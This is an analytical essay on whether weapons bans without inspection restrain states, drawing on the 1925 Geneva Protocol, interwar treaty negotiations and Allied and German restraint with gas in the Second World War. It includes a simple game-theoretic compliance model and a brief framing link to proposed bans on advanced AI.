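# Do Prohibitions Without Verification Restrain States? Chemical Weapons, Other Norms and AI

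## What it means to ban something without inspection

Some international treaties prohibit a weapon or a practice but give nobody the right to check whether states obey. The best-known example is the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war. It was in force throughout the Second World War, when the major powers held huge stocks of gas that no outsider had a right to inspect. They mostly did not use the gas, though they burned cities from the air and sank merchant ships without warning.

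States have kept some bans that lacked inspection and broken others openly, and the Soviet Union secretly violated the ban on biological weapons on a very large scale. Whether bans can hold without inspectors now matters for artificial intelligence too. Proposed AI bans range from particular military uses to the building of superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. For most of these proposals, governments have not agreed on a way to check compliance.

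### Verification, and three kinds of ban

Verification means collecting and judging evidence on whether the parties keep an agreement. The evidence may come from inspectors, sensors, government declarations or intelligence. Verification under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is unusually extensive. The treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), assesses members' declarations, regularly visits the declared military and industrial sites to check whether the declarations are accurate, and carries out "challenge" inspections when a member asks for one, according to a paper on the site of the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2026).

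An uninspected ban is one whose text gives no one the right to check compliance on site. States may still watch one another by their own means, and sometimes that is enough for them. In 1963 the UN General Assembly called on all states to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space. The resolution had no verification clause, but the United States supported it because officials judged that American space-tracking could detect launches and objects in orbit, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States in the Exploration*.

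Bans also differ in what they forbid. A use ban forbids using something but leaves making and storing it lawful. A possession ban forbids making, holding or storing it. A development ban also covers the research or engineering needed to create it. These differences matter a great deal when there are no inspectors, because some violations have more witnesses than others. A gas attack is witnessed mostly by the people attacked. Few people see shells in a depot, and a line of laboratory experiments may be seen by only a dozen people, all of them government employees.

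The Geneva Protocol bans only the use of the weapons it covers. In the *1925 Geneva Protocol Text* (1925), the parties accept the prohibition on gas, extend it to bacteriological methods, and agree to be bound "as between themselves". The text has no clause on inspection, complaint or penalty. Zanders (2025) points out in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* that the treaty belongs to the laws of war and did not in itself stop anyone from acquiring or stockpiling the weapons. Many governments narrowed it further with a reservation, a statement by which a state limits what it accepts when it joins a treaty. Under these reservations, the ban would no longer bind them towards any enemy who broke it or whose allies did. According to NTI's *Geneva Protocol*, the reservations and the contractual wording turned the Protocol into a no-first-use agreement.

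The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 covers both possession and development. Its text, reproduced in the U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, commits parties never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents in types and quantities "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Legality therefore depends on the purpose of the work, and the same bacteria can be lawful in one building and a breach in the next. Yet the convention has no inspectors to check what the work is for. Parties may consult one another, and a party that suspects a breach may take its evidence to the UN Security Council, where each permanent member has a veto.

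| Treaty | What it bans | Who may inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol (1925) | Use in war of poison gas and bacteriological methods | No one |
| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | Nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on celestial bodies or elsewhere in space; bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres on celestial bodies | Other parties, on the Moon and celestial bodies only, by reciprocity and with notice; no one in orbit or on the launch pad |
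| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Manufacture or acquisition of nuclear weapons by states without them; transfer of such weapons by states that have them | International Atomic Energy Agency, at peaceful nuclear activities in states without nuclear weapons |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Development, production, stockpiling, acquisition and retention | No one as of right; the Security Council may investigate a complaint |
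| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Development, production, stockpiling, acquisition, transfer and use | OPCW, routinely at declared sites and at any site on a member's challenge |

Even the treaties with standing inspectorates leave gaps. Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, and only on nuclear material in peaceful activities (UN disarmament office, UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). The Chemical Weapons Convention is broader. It allows a challenge inspection of any facility, declared or not, on a suspected member's territory, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a research centre in Monterey. But the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) reminded its Executive Council in October 2025 that the Secretariat "cannot initiate any investigation"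 and must wait for a member's request (OPCW, 2025).

The prospect of inspections has not kept states from joining the chemical convention either. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI counted 193 parties to it in December 2025. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* lists 189 for the biological convention, and Zanders counts 146 for the Geneva Protocol. SIPRI also reports that by 2023 the OPCW had overseen the destruction of every chemical stockpile that states had declared, which a ban on use alone does not attempt. States may still hold stockpiles they did not declare, and SIPRI lists serious compliance concerns about Syria and Russia.

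### Why states leave bans uninspected

One reason so many treaties lack inspection, despite what it can achieve, is dual use, meaning that a thing has both civilian and military applications. An inspector who finds a chlorine plant can't tell from the plant alone whether the chlorine is meant for weapons. According to The Trench's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015), the negotiators of 1925 already faced this difficulty, and it influenced their choice to ban use. It came up again whenever the powers between the wars tried to limit aircraft, because a factory for airliners could switch to bombers and British officials saw only a "narrow line between commercial and military aviation". Governments could in principle have avoided the problem by banning the civilian product too, but none would give up motor vehicles to make military forces easier to count.

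The cost of inspection explains less than one might expect about why states ban weapons without it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) judge that the budget for inspectors is typically negligible compared with the costs of arming and war. They cite world military spending of about 2.2 per cent of output in 2016, and sending inspectors throughout even a country the size of Iraq would have been cheap compared with invading it. They suspect that the expense of inspection rarely prevents a treaty, though in theory it could.

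Coe and Vaynman argue that states fear inspectors will see more than the treaty requires. Inspectors who visit a base to confirm that it holds no forbidden weapons also learn how its guards and radars are arranged and how many lawful weapons it holds. A treaty has to make one side's arming visible enough to assure the other that nobody is cheating, but not reveal so much that the watching side would rather exploit the information than keep the bargain. They call this the transparency–security trade-off. If no level of access meets both requirements, states will not agree to a treaty with inspections.

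Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991 is their clearest case. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. It mostly resisted visits to presidential palaces and to the Special Security Office, which hid weapons work and also guarded Saddam Hussein. At the time, the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and was supporting attempts to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons. Britain resisted inspection in the 1930s because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and the First Lord of the Admiralty did not want France, which relied on a British guarantee, to learn of the "bareness of the cupboard".

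Inspections can be designed to reduce the trade-off. In the talks that led to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own plants. The final treaty relied on narrower access, including a sensor at a missile factory that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of other missiles. The trade-off also depends on what a ban covers. Inspectors can check that a country makes no fissile material by watching a few large, slow plants, but checking that it does not turn existing material into warheads could require access to many military bases.

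Some treaties have no inspectors because the parties can monitor each other without them. Coe and Vaynman call these "closed" deals, in contrast to "open" ones with cooperative monitoring. The Washington and London naval treaties limited battleships between the wars without an inspection clause. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them during construction. American–Soviet talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded a few years later, after satellites had made silos visible.

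The theory fits these cases well, but it is hard to test strictly because the historian who judges whether a trade-off was "severe" already knows whether the talks failed. The arms races in the study account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but the trade-off may have caused a much smaller share.

States also ask for less assurance when they think less is at stake. This helps explain why the Biological Weapons Convention bans possession without inspection, even though breaches are about as hard to see as those of any ban. During negotiations, the United States argued for dealing with biological weapons first because many states kept chemical weapons as a deterrent and would not give them up without reliable assurance that others had too. Biological weapons seemed easier to deal with. France abstained when the General Assembly commended the convention,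 partly because it found the controls inadequate.

### Rival explanations, and what non-use can prove

When states keep a ban that has no inspectors, either something else restrains them or they need no restraint. Scholars have proposed several explanations. One is deterrence, which means preventing an act by threatening harm that outweighs its gain; in the case of gas, states threatened to retaliate with gas. A closely related explanation is reciprocity, which means keeping a rule for as long as the other side keeps it. Others are military utility, or how much a weapon helps its user compared with other uses of the same resources, and organisational culture, or the beliefs within an armed service about the right way to fight. For example, an army that thinks gas is a nuisance will not train for it or ask for it.

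A rule may also hold because breaking it carries a stigma. A norm is a shared expectation about how actors of a certain kind should behave, and a taboo is a norm so strong that breaking it feels wrong or unthinkable, whatever the gain. Finally, a rule may hold because its line is clear. Enemies can converge on "no gas" without any agreement because, unlike "not much gas", it stands out to both. Such an outcome is called a focal point.

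These causes usually act together. During the Second World War, President Roosevelt appealed to both stigma and reciprocity when he declared that general opinion had outlawed chemical weapons and that the United States would never use them "unless they are first used by our enemies". The Geneva Protocol did not bind him, since the United States ratified it only in 1975. In *Norms and Deterrence*, the political scientists Price and Tannenwald report a near-consensus among scholars of the war that three things together prevented the use of gas: mutual warnings of retaliation; abhorrence, reinforced by public opinion and the Protocol; and armed forces that were not ready to use it.

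It is hard to tell how much a prohibition contributes to non-use, because non-use is evidence of restraint only when a state could have gained by using the weapon. Every state would comply with a ban on war elephants, for example, but the treaty would deserve no credit because no state has a military use for them. Testing whether a prohibition restrains states therefore requires cases in which a government had the weapon and could have gained by using it. Even then, the government may have held back out of fear rather than because of the norm.

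Price and Tannenwald look for wars in which one side faced no threat of retaliation in kind. They list Korea, Vietnam, the French wars in Indochina and Algeria, the Soviet war in Afghanistan and others, and say that gas went unused in all of them. They emphasize the Pacific war, where they believe gas would have been enormously effective against Japanese troops dug into caves and tunnels. If they are right that there was no such threat and that gas would have been effective, neither fear of retaliation nor low utility can explain the restraint.

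But each of those premises can be challenged. Retaliation can fall on an ally or in another theatre. The usefulness of gas is even harder to establish, because it depends on wind and logistics, and Price and Tannenwald themselves describe the controversy over its military value as never definitively resolved. Explaining a decision also requires knowing how useful commanders thought gas was at the time, and their estimate may have been lower than a historian's.

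Violations are easier to interpret than compliance. A government that releases gas shows that, for that government at that moment, the gain outweighed all the restraints combined. Bans on possession and development provide less evidence than bans on use, because a secret breach looks exactly like compliance until somebody defects or a laboratory has an accident.

### One inequality for all of them

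The following illustration uses simple arithmetic to compare the explanations. It relies on standard reasoning about repeated games, in which players meet many times and can respond to each other's earlier conduct. No one has measured the quantities in it for any real ban.

Suppose a state can violate a ban in any period, say any year. Violating brings it a gain g and costs it s, the moral or domestic price: officials who refuse or resign, voters who object, leaders who cannot stomach it. Other states detect the violation with probability p. Once they do, mutual restraint ends, and the violator is worse off by L in every later period than it would have been had everyone kept the ban. The state values a payoff next period at δ times the same payoff now, where the discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1. Seen from today, the later losses add up to

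δL + δ²L + δ³L + … = δL/(1 − δ).

They arrive only if others detect the violation, so the expected loss is p times that sum. The state complies if

g − s ≤ δpL/(1 − δ).

The same condition applies to a state that plans to keep cheating until someone catches it. The state collects g − s now, expects to lose δpL/(1 − δ), and with probability 1 − p starts the next period in the same position. The plan's value V therefore satisfies V = (g − s) − δpL/(1 − δ) + δ(1 − p)V. Solving for V shows that it is positive exactly when the inequality fails.

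Suppose δ = 0.9 and L = 1. If detection is certain (p = 1), the right side is 0.9/0.1 = 9, so a gain of 2 would not tempt even a government without scruples. If p = 0.02, the right side is 0.18, and a government forgoes the same gain only if its reluctance, s, is at least 1.82. Without that reluctance, cheating until caught is worth about 15, and detection takes 50 periods on average. A gas attack on an army in the field resembles the first case, and a weapons laboratory inside a civilian institute resembles the second. A use ban can do without inspectors more easily than a possession ban can, mainly because the victim of an attack detects the violation.

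Each explanation affects one or more of the variables. Low military utility, or a service culture that places little value on the weapon, makes g small. Stigma enters through s. Fear of retaliation and the loss of reciprocity make up L. A clear line raises p because nobody can argue afterwards about whether a state crossed it, and it makes L more credible because the other side knows when to end its own restraint. Patience also matters. At δ = 0.5, which fairly describes a government that does not expect to survive the year, even certain detection yields a right side of only 1, so the gain of 2 outweighs it.

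The model is simple because it makes strong assumptions. It treats the state as a single calculating actor that knows all the numbers. The state's opponents always respond to a detected breach and never forgive; if they relent after a few periods, L shrinks. They also never raise a false alarm, though in practice a false alarm could end restraint that everyone was keeping. L is net of whatever the violator still gains from the weapon after exposure. The violator incurs s whether or not foreigners find out.

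The inequality also treats its terms as independent, and they may not be. Price and Tannenwald ask why fear of retaliation with gas should have restrained anyone more than fear of incendiary raids, which all sides risked. They answer that the norm had already set gas apart as a special threshold. They add that armies were unprepared partly because legal and moral opposition had kept gas from becoming a standard weapon. If they are right, stigma had lowered g and raised L before any wartime leader weighed using gas, and an analyst who counts stigma only in s will underestimate its effect.

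Coe and Vaynman's model of a closed deal contains the nearest published relative. In their notation, slightly simplified, a state keeps an uninspected limit on arming if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V).

k is the cost of one period's secret effort, λ is the chance that the effort produces the weapon in that period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. W is what the state could get from conflict once armed, and S is the surplus that the deal creates for the two sides together compared with punishment. V no longer means the value of the cheating plan above; it is now what the state gets if caught and punished. The left side is the reward at risk, and the right side is the temptation to cheat. Their model has no separate term for conscience, so a state in it complies because it would not gain by cheating.

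Both formulas assume that others can still punish a violator after the breach. If the weapon gives the first violator a permanent victory before anyone can respond, the violator loses nothing when mutual restraint ends. L is then zero, so the right side is zero for any p and the condition becomes g ≤ s. In the example, a gain of 2 now requires an s of at least 2, even with certain detection. A partial victory lowers L without eliminating it. With L at 0.1 and p at 1, the right side is 0.9, so s must be at least 1.1.

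Coe and Vaynman reach a more hopeful result for the same danger. They show that a deal is possible however decisive the weapon, if monitoring is good enough and exposes no other secrets, because the other side sees the effort begin and responds just as it would have without a treaty. Their model assumes that a single period's work makes only modest progress, which leaves time to react. Such early detection stops the violator before it collects g, whereas the illustration above includes only punishment afterwards. It requires observing the project before it is finished, which usually means inspectors if the project is small, fast or dual-use. Without them, a ban on a decisive weapon depends on how strongly governments are repelled by the idea of building it, or on their believing that it would not work.

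## How the Geneva Protocol came to ban the use of gas and not its production

The first treaty ban on gas weapons came before the weapons existed. In 1899, twenty-six states met at The Hague to limit armaments. They failed, but they agreed on several rules about how to fight. In one declaration, which the ICRC reproduces as *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, the parties renounced projectiles "the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases".

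A state that signed the gas declaration gave up little, because no army had gas shells. Delegates may have accepted the ban because they thought it unimportant, as is commonly argued, but at least some of them took it seriously. According to Zanders, they adopted a separate ban on poison without discussion and then debated the gas declaration extensively. The American naval delegate, Captain Alfred Thayer Mahan, opposed it, arguing that an untested weapon might prove decisive in a future war without causing needless suffering. Britain also declined to sign, saying that the American refusal had broken the consensus, and joined only in 1907 (FCDO (1907)).

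The declaration did not prevent gas warfare. In April 1915, German troops outside Ypres opened chlorine cylinders and let the gas drift over the Allied trenches. The declaration covered only projectiles, so this attack fell outside its wording. But armies on both sides later fired gas shells, which it did cover, so the loophole can't fully explain why the declaration failed. The declaration also lapsed whenever a power that had not accepted it joined the war, so the American entry in 1917 would have released any state still complying.

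After the war the victors banned production, but only in Germany and the countries that had fought on its side. Article 171 of the Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to make or import gas weapons, and Article 172 required it to disclose how it had made them. Britain had asked for more, including a right to inspect the German plants. President Wilson suspected that the Europeans wanted the trade secrets of Germany's chemical industry, which led the world, and France doubted that inspection of arms reductions would work. The negotiators dropped inspection from Article 172. Wilson's objection resembles the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, except that it came from one of the victors.

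### The experts and the American delegation at Washington

In November 1921, the United States invited Britain, France, Italy and Japan to Washington for talks on naval arms. A subcommittee of experts considered gas, and on 6 January 1922 it reported, in a memorandum quoted by Zanders, that research into new war gases "cannot be prohibited, restricted or supervised". The experts also thought it impossible to restrict manufacture, because industry was using several of the gases in growing amounts. A minority believed that laws might limit the quantities produced.

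The memorandum also gave two arguments against banning use. The first was that no nation would dare rely on an agreement that an unscrupulous enemy might break on finding its opponents unprepared. The second was that many high explosives give off gases that affect people in the same way as war gases. After the first battle, each side would therefore find men dead or injured from gas and wonder whether the enemy had broken the ban, and either side could use that doubt as an excuse for a heavy gas attack. The experts concluded that governments could ban the use of gas against cities and other large groups of noncombatants, but could not limit its use against armed forces.

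The American delegation rejected this conclusion, although its own experts had favoured it. A Japanese writer, Sotokichi Katsuizumi, recalled that they "were firmly for the unrestricted use of poison gases". To overrule them, the delegation read out a report by an advisory committee that President Harding had chosen to represent prominent national organisations. The committee called for chemical warfare to be abolished. The Navy's General Board agreed, warning that gas "threatens to become so efficient as to endanger the very existence of civilization", according to The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol*. Elihu Root, a former secretary of state, then drafted a ban on use, citing the Versailles Treaty. The five powers adopted it, with small changes, as Article V of a treaty on submarines and gas.

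Root's draft did not cover research or manufacture, so he did not have to answer the experts' claims about them. He did have to address their worry about an unscrupulous enemy. He granted that governments would break rules in the stress of war, but argued that public opinion could enforce a "clear and simple" rule and that the violator's punishment would mean "national ruin". The recent war offered little evidence for this argument. By 1918, Zanders writes, frontline soldiers regarded gas as one nuisance among many, and protests against it came mostly from individuals and small groups.

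Canada's delegate, Sir Robert Borden, expected less of the article. He wrote of the "practical impossibility" of stopping peacetime preparations and thought that even nations that did not intend to use gas would have to keep studying it for defence. He still saw no reason not to condemn its use. The U.S. Senate approved the treaty without a dissenting vote, according to *Primary Documents*, an online collection of wartime texts. But the treaty could not enter into force without France, which refused to ratify it because of its rules on submarines.

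### Lord Cecil's plan to publish gas research

In 1920, the League of Nations' military advisers told its Council that limits on peacetime production would not restrict the use of gas in war and that a ban on laboratory research was out of the question. In 1921, Lord Robert Cecil, a British politician who then represented South Africa at the League, proposed instead that it consider asking scientists to publish their work on war gases. He argued that if all nations shared the knowledge, using gas would become impracticable and therefore improbable. The plan required no inspectors, but it depended on the cooperation of the people who knew the secrets.

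The League's committee on intellectual cooperation could not suggest a way to get scientists to publish. In 1922, the commission studying the proposal concluded that an appeal would serve no useful purpose and would not make the use of gas less likely. The former belligerents were continuing their gas programmes, so the chemists who knew most were presumably not free to publish.

Cecil then proposed a more modest inquiry into what gas would do in a future war, which would leave out how to make it. A special committee consulted thirteen scientists, eight of whom replied. The League approved the committee's report in 1924 but never officially released it, and Zanders knows of no country that published it. Even so, some of the scientists' opinions became important in 1925.

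### From an export ban to a ban on use

In May 1925, delegations from forty-four states met in Geneva to negotiate a treaty on the arms trade. On 7 May, the head of the American delegation, Congressman Theodore Burton, proposed a ban on exporting gases "intended or designed for use in connection with operations of war". He acknowledged that it would be difficult to distinguish war gases from industrial ones, and that states that made gas could still arm themselves while others could no longer buy it.

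The conference first sent the proposal to its legal committee, which could not agree whether international law already prohibited gas warfare. The answer mattered because the draft treaty allowed governments to license exports only of arms whose "use is not prohibited by international law". Without an existing ban on use, a ban on exports would forbid trade in a lawful weapon.

The military committee took up the question on 26 May. General de Marinis of Italy, who had served on Cecil's special committee, later presented its findings to the conference and quoted the scientists it had consulted. André Mayer of the Collège de France had written that making medicines differed very little from making harmful substances for war. Joaquin Zanetti of Columbia University had warned that chemical factories could switch to war production "almost overnight". According to The Trench, the French delegate,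 Colonel Réquin, thought a treaty might at best ban the export of certain filled shells, but never that of the chemicals themselves.

De Marinis added that even a workable export ban would do nothing against powers with highly developed chemical industries, and would put states without such industries in a "dangerous position of inferiority". The Turkish delegate, Colonel Mehmed Tevfik Bey, said that if some states prepared for gas warfare in peacetime, others would have to import gas. Brazil's delegate wanted a second treaty, on the private manufacture of arms, to put producers and non-producers on an equal footing. Colonel Lowe, for the British Empire, said that "merely to prohibit the export of gas would not prevent its use".

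Russia was a further problem because it was not at the conference and was not a party to the Versailles or Washington treaties. De Marinis expected it to reserve its position. Britain and Italy suggested a special conference that Russia might be persuaded to attend, and the military committee unanimously recommended one.

The Swiss delegate, Colonel Lohner, objected to this delay when the general committee met on 5 June. He wanted the conference to declare that international law already forbade gas warfare. Burton replied that the states present could prepare a text at once from Article V of the Washington treaty and leave it open for others to sign. If they would not act, he said, President Coolidge was ready to call his own conference. *Chemical Warfare* (1925), in New Zealand's Otago Daily Times, presented this threat as the prompt for the new protocol. NTI credits France with the idea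 of a protocol on use, but Zanders's more detailed account traces it to the exchange between Lohner and Burton.

Hungary had asked the conference to exempt protective equipment from any export ban and, in the spirit of Cecil's plan, to make public all discoveries about defence against gas. Critics replied that rules on defence would imply that gas warfare might still happen, and Hungary withdrew the proposal.

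Poland had more success in adding germ weapons to the ban, which it had wanted to do from the start. When the draft protocol left them out, General Sosnkowski protested that, compared with gas, states could make them "more easily, more cheaply and with absolute secrecy", and that no one could confine their effects to a chosen area. Burton accepted the addition immediately. For Sosnkowski, the secrecy of production was a reason to ban the weapon, even though the ban would not cover production. The delegates signed the Protocol on 17 June.

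### How much the difficulty of checking mattered

The dual-use objection was that a ban would be hard to check and that war gases were hard to define, because any list of them would also have restricted lawful trade. The delegates at Geneva talked mainly about definition, with good reason, since even a government that wanted to comply with the export ban would not have known which sales to stop.

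The export ban would have deprived states without a chemical industry of their only source of gas while their neighbours kept theirs. That objection was enough to defeat the proposal, and better checking would not have answered it, even if inspectors at every port had known what buyers intended. Russia's absence mainly strengthened the case for waiting. It explains less of the defeat because an outsider with gas also threatens the parties to a ban on use, and the delegates adopted that ban anyway.

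A universal ban on production would have removed the inequality between producers and non-producers, so the difficulty of checking is a more important reason for its absence here. But the conference had no mandate to negotiate disarmament, and the Protocol's drafters never had to choose between banning production and banning use. The Washington experts and the League's military advisers made the case against supervising production.

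Those officers served governments that wanted to keep their gas, so it is hard to tell how far the difficulty of checking was just an excuse. The Allies saw some value in a production ban, since they had been willing to impose one on the defeated countries, but they would not accept one themselves. The problem of definition was easier to solve. By the early 1930s, as The Trench recounts, League committees had worked out a rule that judged a chemical by its intended purpose instead of its name. Yet the treaty that banned production, with inspectors to check it, came only in 1993.

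The export ban probably failed because it would have treated states unequally and interfered with ordinary trade. Production probably stayed off the agenda because a ban on it could not be checked and the great powers wanted to keep their weapons. The experts' fear of an unscrupulous enemy connects these last two reasons, since a government that cannot see its rival's stocks has a reason to keep its own.

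### A contract that retaliation enforces

The Protocol's legal form suited governments with that fear. The phrase "as between themselves" made it a contract among its parties. Under the *1925 Geneva Protocol Text*, a state is bound once it ratifies, and only toward other states that have ratified. Zanders notes that the wording also left parties free to use gas against colonial peoples and insurgents, who could not join.

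On his reading, the contract also allowed a party attacked with gas to reply with gas. States with reservations could also use gas against the violator's allies, even those that had kept the Protocol. This gave each member of an alliance a reason to restrain the others, but it also meant that one member's violation could spread gas warfare across a whole coalition.

Retaliation was thus the only penalty for using gas first, and only a state that had gas, or an ally with gas, could retaliate. In the previous section's inequality, retaliation adds almost nothing to L when the victim has no means to retaliate. The Protocol therefore gave the least protection to states without a chemical industry, whose weakness had helped to defeat the export ban. A ban on production without inspections could have made this worse, because honest states would have given up their means of retaliation while cheats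 kept their gas.

The conventions of 1972 and 1993 replaced this bargain with prohibitions that apply whatever another state does. Most parties have since withdrawn their reservations to the Protocol to avoid contradicting the conventions. Most countries and legal scholars now regard the Protocol's ban as customary law, which binds states that never joined.

In 1939, customary law offered less certainty, so it mattered more which states had ratified. Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, China and the Soviet Union were all parties. The Soviet Union, whose absence had troubled the delegates, had joined in 1928. The United States and Japan had signed in 1925 but had not ratified. Japan did so only in 1970, and the United States, which had proposed the text, stayed outside for half a century. Neither therefore had any obligation to the other under the Protocol when war came to the Pacific.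 According to Zanders, the Protocol had 147 parties by June 2025.

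## Fear of retaliation and the unused gas of the Second World War

The Geneva Protocol left it to the victim of a gas attack and the victim's allies to punish the attacker. During the Second World War, most of the great powers had enough gas to do so. In American Heritage's *Why We Didn't Use Poison Gas in World War II*, the historian Barton Bernstein puts production of chemical agents at about 135,000 tons for the United States, 70,000 for Germany, 40,000 for Britain and 7,500 for Japan, but gives no figure for the Soviet Union. Tonnage is a poor guide to killing power, because only Germany had nerve agents, which kill within minutes by paralysing the breathing muscles. Germany stockpiled more than 12,000 tons of the first of them, tabun, according to *Tabun (nerve agent)* on Kris Yotam's wiki, which would be about a sixth of Bernstein's German total.

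The American stockpile grew from almost nothing. Through the mid-1930s the Army's Chemical Warfare Service had about 500 soldiers and an average budget of $1.5 million a year. In 1942 it had a billion dollars and more than 60,000 employees, though it also made incendiary bombs and flame-throwers.

### Silence or public threats

At first the Allies kept quiet about their preparations. The heads of Britain's armed services, Pound, Dill and Portal (1941), advised against encouraging American newspapers to write about German gas. They wanted no publicity yet, and the British press would follow the American papers.

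The American cabinet divided over a similar question soon after Pearl Harbor. Secretary of State Cordell Hull wanted the United States to declare that it would observe the Protocol, which it had not ratified, and Navy Secretary Frank Knox agreed. Secretary of War Henry Stimson objected that a declaration would start a moral and political debate at home, delay the production of gas and make the country look weak to enemies who had repeatedly broken treaties. "The only deterrent is fear of our retaliation", he wrote, and for the present he wanted the government to say nothing. He and Hull disagreed about how to stop others from using gas, and Stimson was not asking to use it first.

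American officers had earlier planned to start gas warfare. Trefz, in *Re-examining the History of Chemical Warfare Part IV*, quotes the historian John Ellis van Courtland Moon on the 1938 war plan against Japan, which authorised toxic agents "from the inception of hostilities". Trefz thinks European governments were more cautious because enemy aircraft could reach their cities, while no one could yet bomb the United States from another continent.

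Stimson's policy of silence lasted only a few months. In May 1942 Churchill, who feared that Germany would use gas against the Russians, publicly warned Hitler that Britain would respond with gas on German cities. He said Britain would not use gas first but had prepared "on a formidable scale", according to a press report in TimeGhost's *Poison gas (4-24-43)*. Welles, the American under-secretary of state, recorded in *Memorandum of Conversation* that China's foreign minister had asked for a similar threat against Japan after gas shells and bombs caused serious losses in eastern Chekiang. In *Statement on Japanese Use of Poison Gas*, Roosevelt (1942) promised that the United States would treat further gas attacks on China or any other ally as attacks on itself and retaliate "in kind and in full measure". The Chemical Warfare Service reported with some satisfaction in its *Chemical Warfare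 Bulletin* (1942) that many American newspapers had welcomed the two leaders' warnings.

*Geneva Protocol on Chemical Warfare* describes the warnings of 1942 as a change from a pledge based on mutual restraint to an explicit threat of massive retaliation. Churchill intended to carry out his threat. In February 1943, when London heard that Germany might use gas in the Donets Basin, he told his chiefs of staff that Britain would respond by "drenching the German cities with gas", according to *The Nazis Developed Sarin Gas but Hitler Was Afraid to Use It*. In June 1943 Roosevelt repeated the American threat and categorically promised never to use gas first. By Bernstein's account in American Heritage, that promise also restrained Roosevelt's own officers. Some planners knew his view and did not seriously consider gas, so he never received staff papers that might have pushed him to change his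 mind.

Roosevelt did not carry out the threat he had made on China's behalf. Reports of Japanese gas attacks kept arriving, but he and his advisers attributed the attacks to local commanders. In *Holding Their Breath*, a EuropeNow review of Marion Girard Dorsey's 2023 book on the Allies and gas, the historian Richard Overy agrees with her that retaliation required solid knowledge that the enemy had approved gas as a tactic. The Allies never had such proof from China. The victims who witnessed the attacks were far from the US government, which had reasons not to look for a pretext to retaliate.

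### Tarawa, Bari and Normandy

The first serious American proposal to start gas warfare came after the battle of Tarawa, a Pacific atoll where the United States suffered more than 3,400 casualties in four days. In mid-December 1943 Major General William Porter, head of the Chemical Warfare Service, asked his Army superiors to begin using gas. He argued that American air superiority left Japan unable to retaliate and that gas could shorten the war and save many American lives.

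Major General Thomas Handy of the Army's Operations Division refused because he worried that Germany might take American use of gas in the Pacific as an excuse to use it against the coming landings in France. Europe was the primary theatre, and an amphibious assault there would be hard enough without gas. Handy expected German leaders to treat the war as one conflict, as did the governments whose reservations to the Protocol covered an enemy's allies. He did not claim that gas was immoral or that it would fail against Japanese troops.

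Preparing to retaliate could itself provoke an attack, because an enemy who discovered gas near the front might assume that he was about to be attacked and strike first. In December 1943 a German air raid on the Italian port of Bari damaged a ship carrying mustard gas, and the gas escaped. According to EuropeNow, the Allies went to great lengths to hide the truth. The cargo was lawful under the Protocol, but an enemy could not tell from the cargo whether the Allies planned to retaliate or to attack, and the Allies had no trusted third party to vouch for their intentions.

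Before D-Day, the British chiefs of staff were worried about General Eisenhower's plan to use white phosphorus, which makes smoke and starts fires. They feared that firing it mainly at troops would violate the Protocol and lead Germany to retaliate with gas. The Ministry of Defence found it difficult "to draw a firm line" between the legal and the possibly illegal uses. Eisenhower refused to give way. The dispute reached Churchill only on 21 June 1944, after the first assault, and he apparently did not pursue it.

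Normandy tested German restraint because Germany could have gained a great deal from using gas there. An American Army expert concluded after the war that gas could have delayed the cross-Channel attack by six months, long enough for Germany to finish its new V-weapons.

### Churchill's demand of July 1944

About a week after D-Day, Germany began launching V-1 flying bombs at Britain. They killed 2,700 people, injured 10,000 and damaged more than 200,000 homes. In July Churchill asked his military advisers for a "cold-blooded calculation" of whether using gas would benefit Britain. He was considering gassing the cities of the Ruhr and many others, which would leave most of their inhabitants needing constant medical attention. He would use gas only if it was a matter of life or death or would shorten the war by a year. He dismissed the moral objection as "simply a question of fashion". He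 pointed out that in the previous war all sides had used gas and bombing open cities was thought to be forbidden, whereas now everybody bombed cities as a matter of course.

The planners made the calculation Churchill had asked for and advised against using gas. Gas raids would take aircraft away from the bombing of German industry and cities, which they thought more effective. They doubted that gas would be decisive, and they thought Germany would probably retaliate against England with devastating effect, and perhaps elsewhere in Europe and against Allied prisoners of war. Churchill told an associate that he was "not at all convinced" but gave in, complaining that he could not prevail against "the parsons and the warriors at the same time".

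The same advisers were more hopeful about anthrax, which they thought might change the course of the war. The obstacle was supply, because Britain depended on the United States for anthrax and would not have had enough until well into 1945.

Overy writes that Churchill had already contemplated using gas first in 1940, in breach of the Protocol, against a German landing in southern England. In 1943 and 1944 the Royal Air Force expanded its stocks of gas bombs and listed German cities to attack, but it planned to use the bombs only if Germany used gas first. The British record gives little reason to think that the treaty alone would have stopped Churchill if his country had faced defeat. In 1944, when Britain was not facing defeat, he needed the agreement of military advisers who thought it would lose more than it gained by using gas.

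### What Hitler believed about Allied gas

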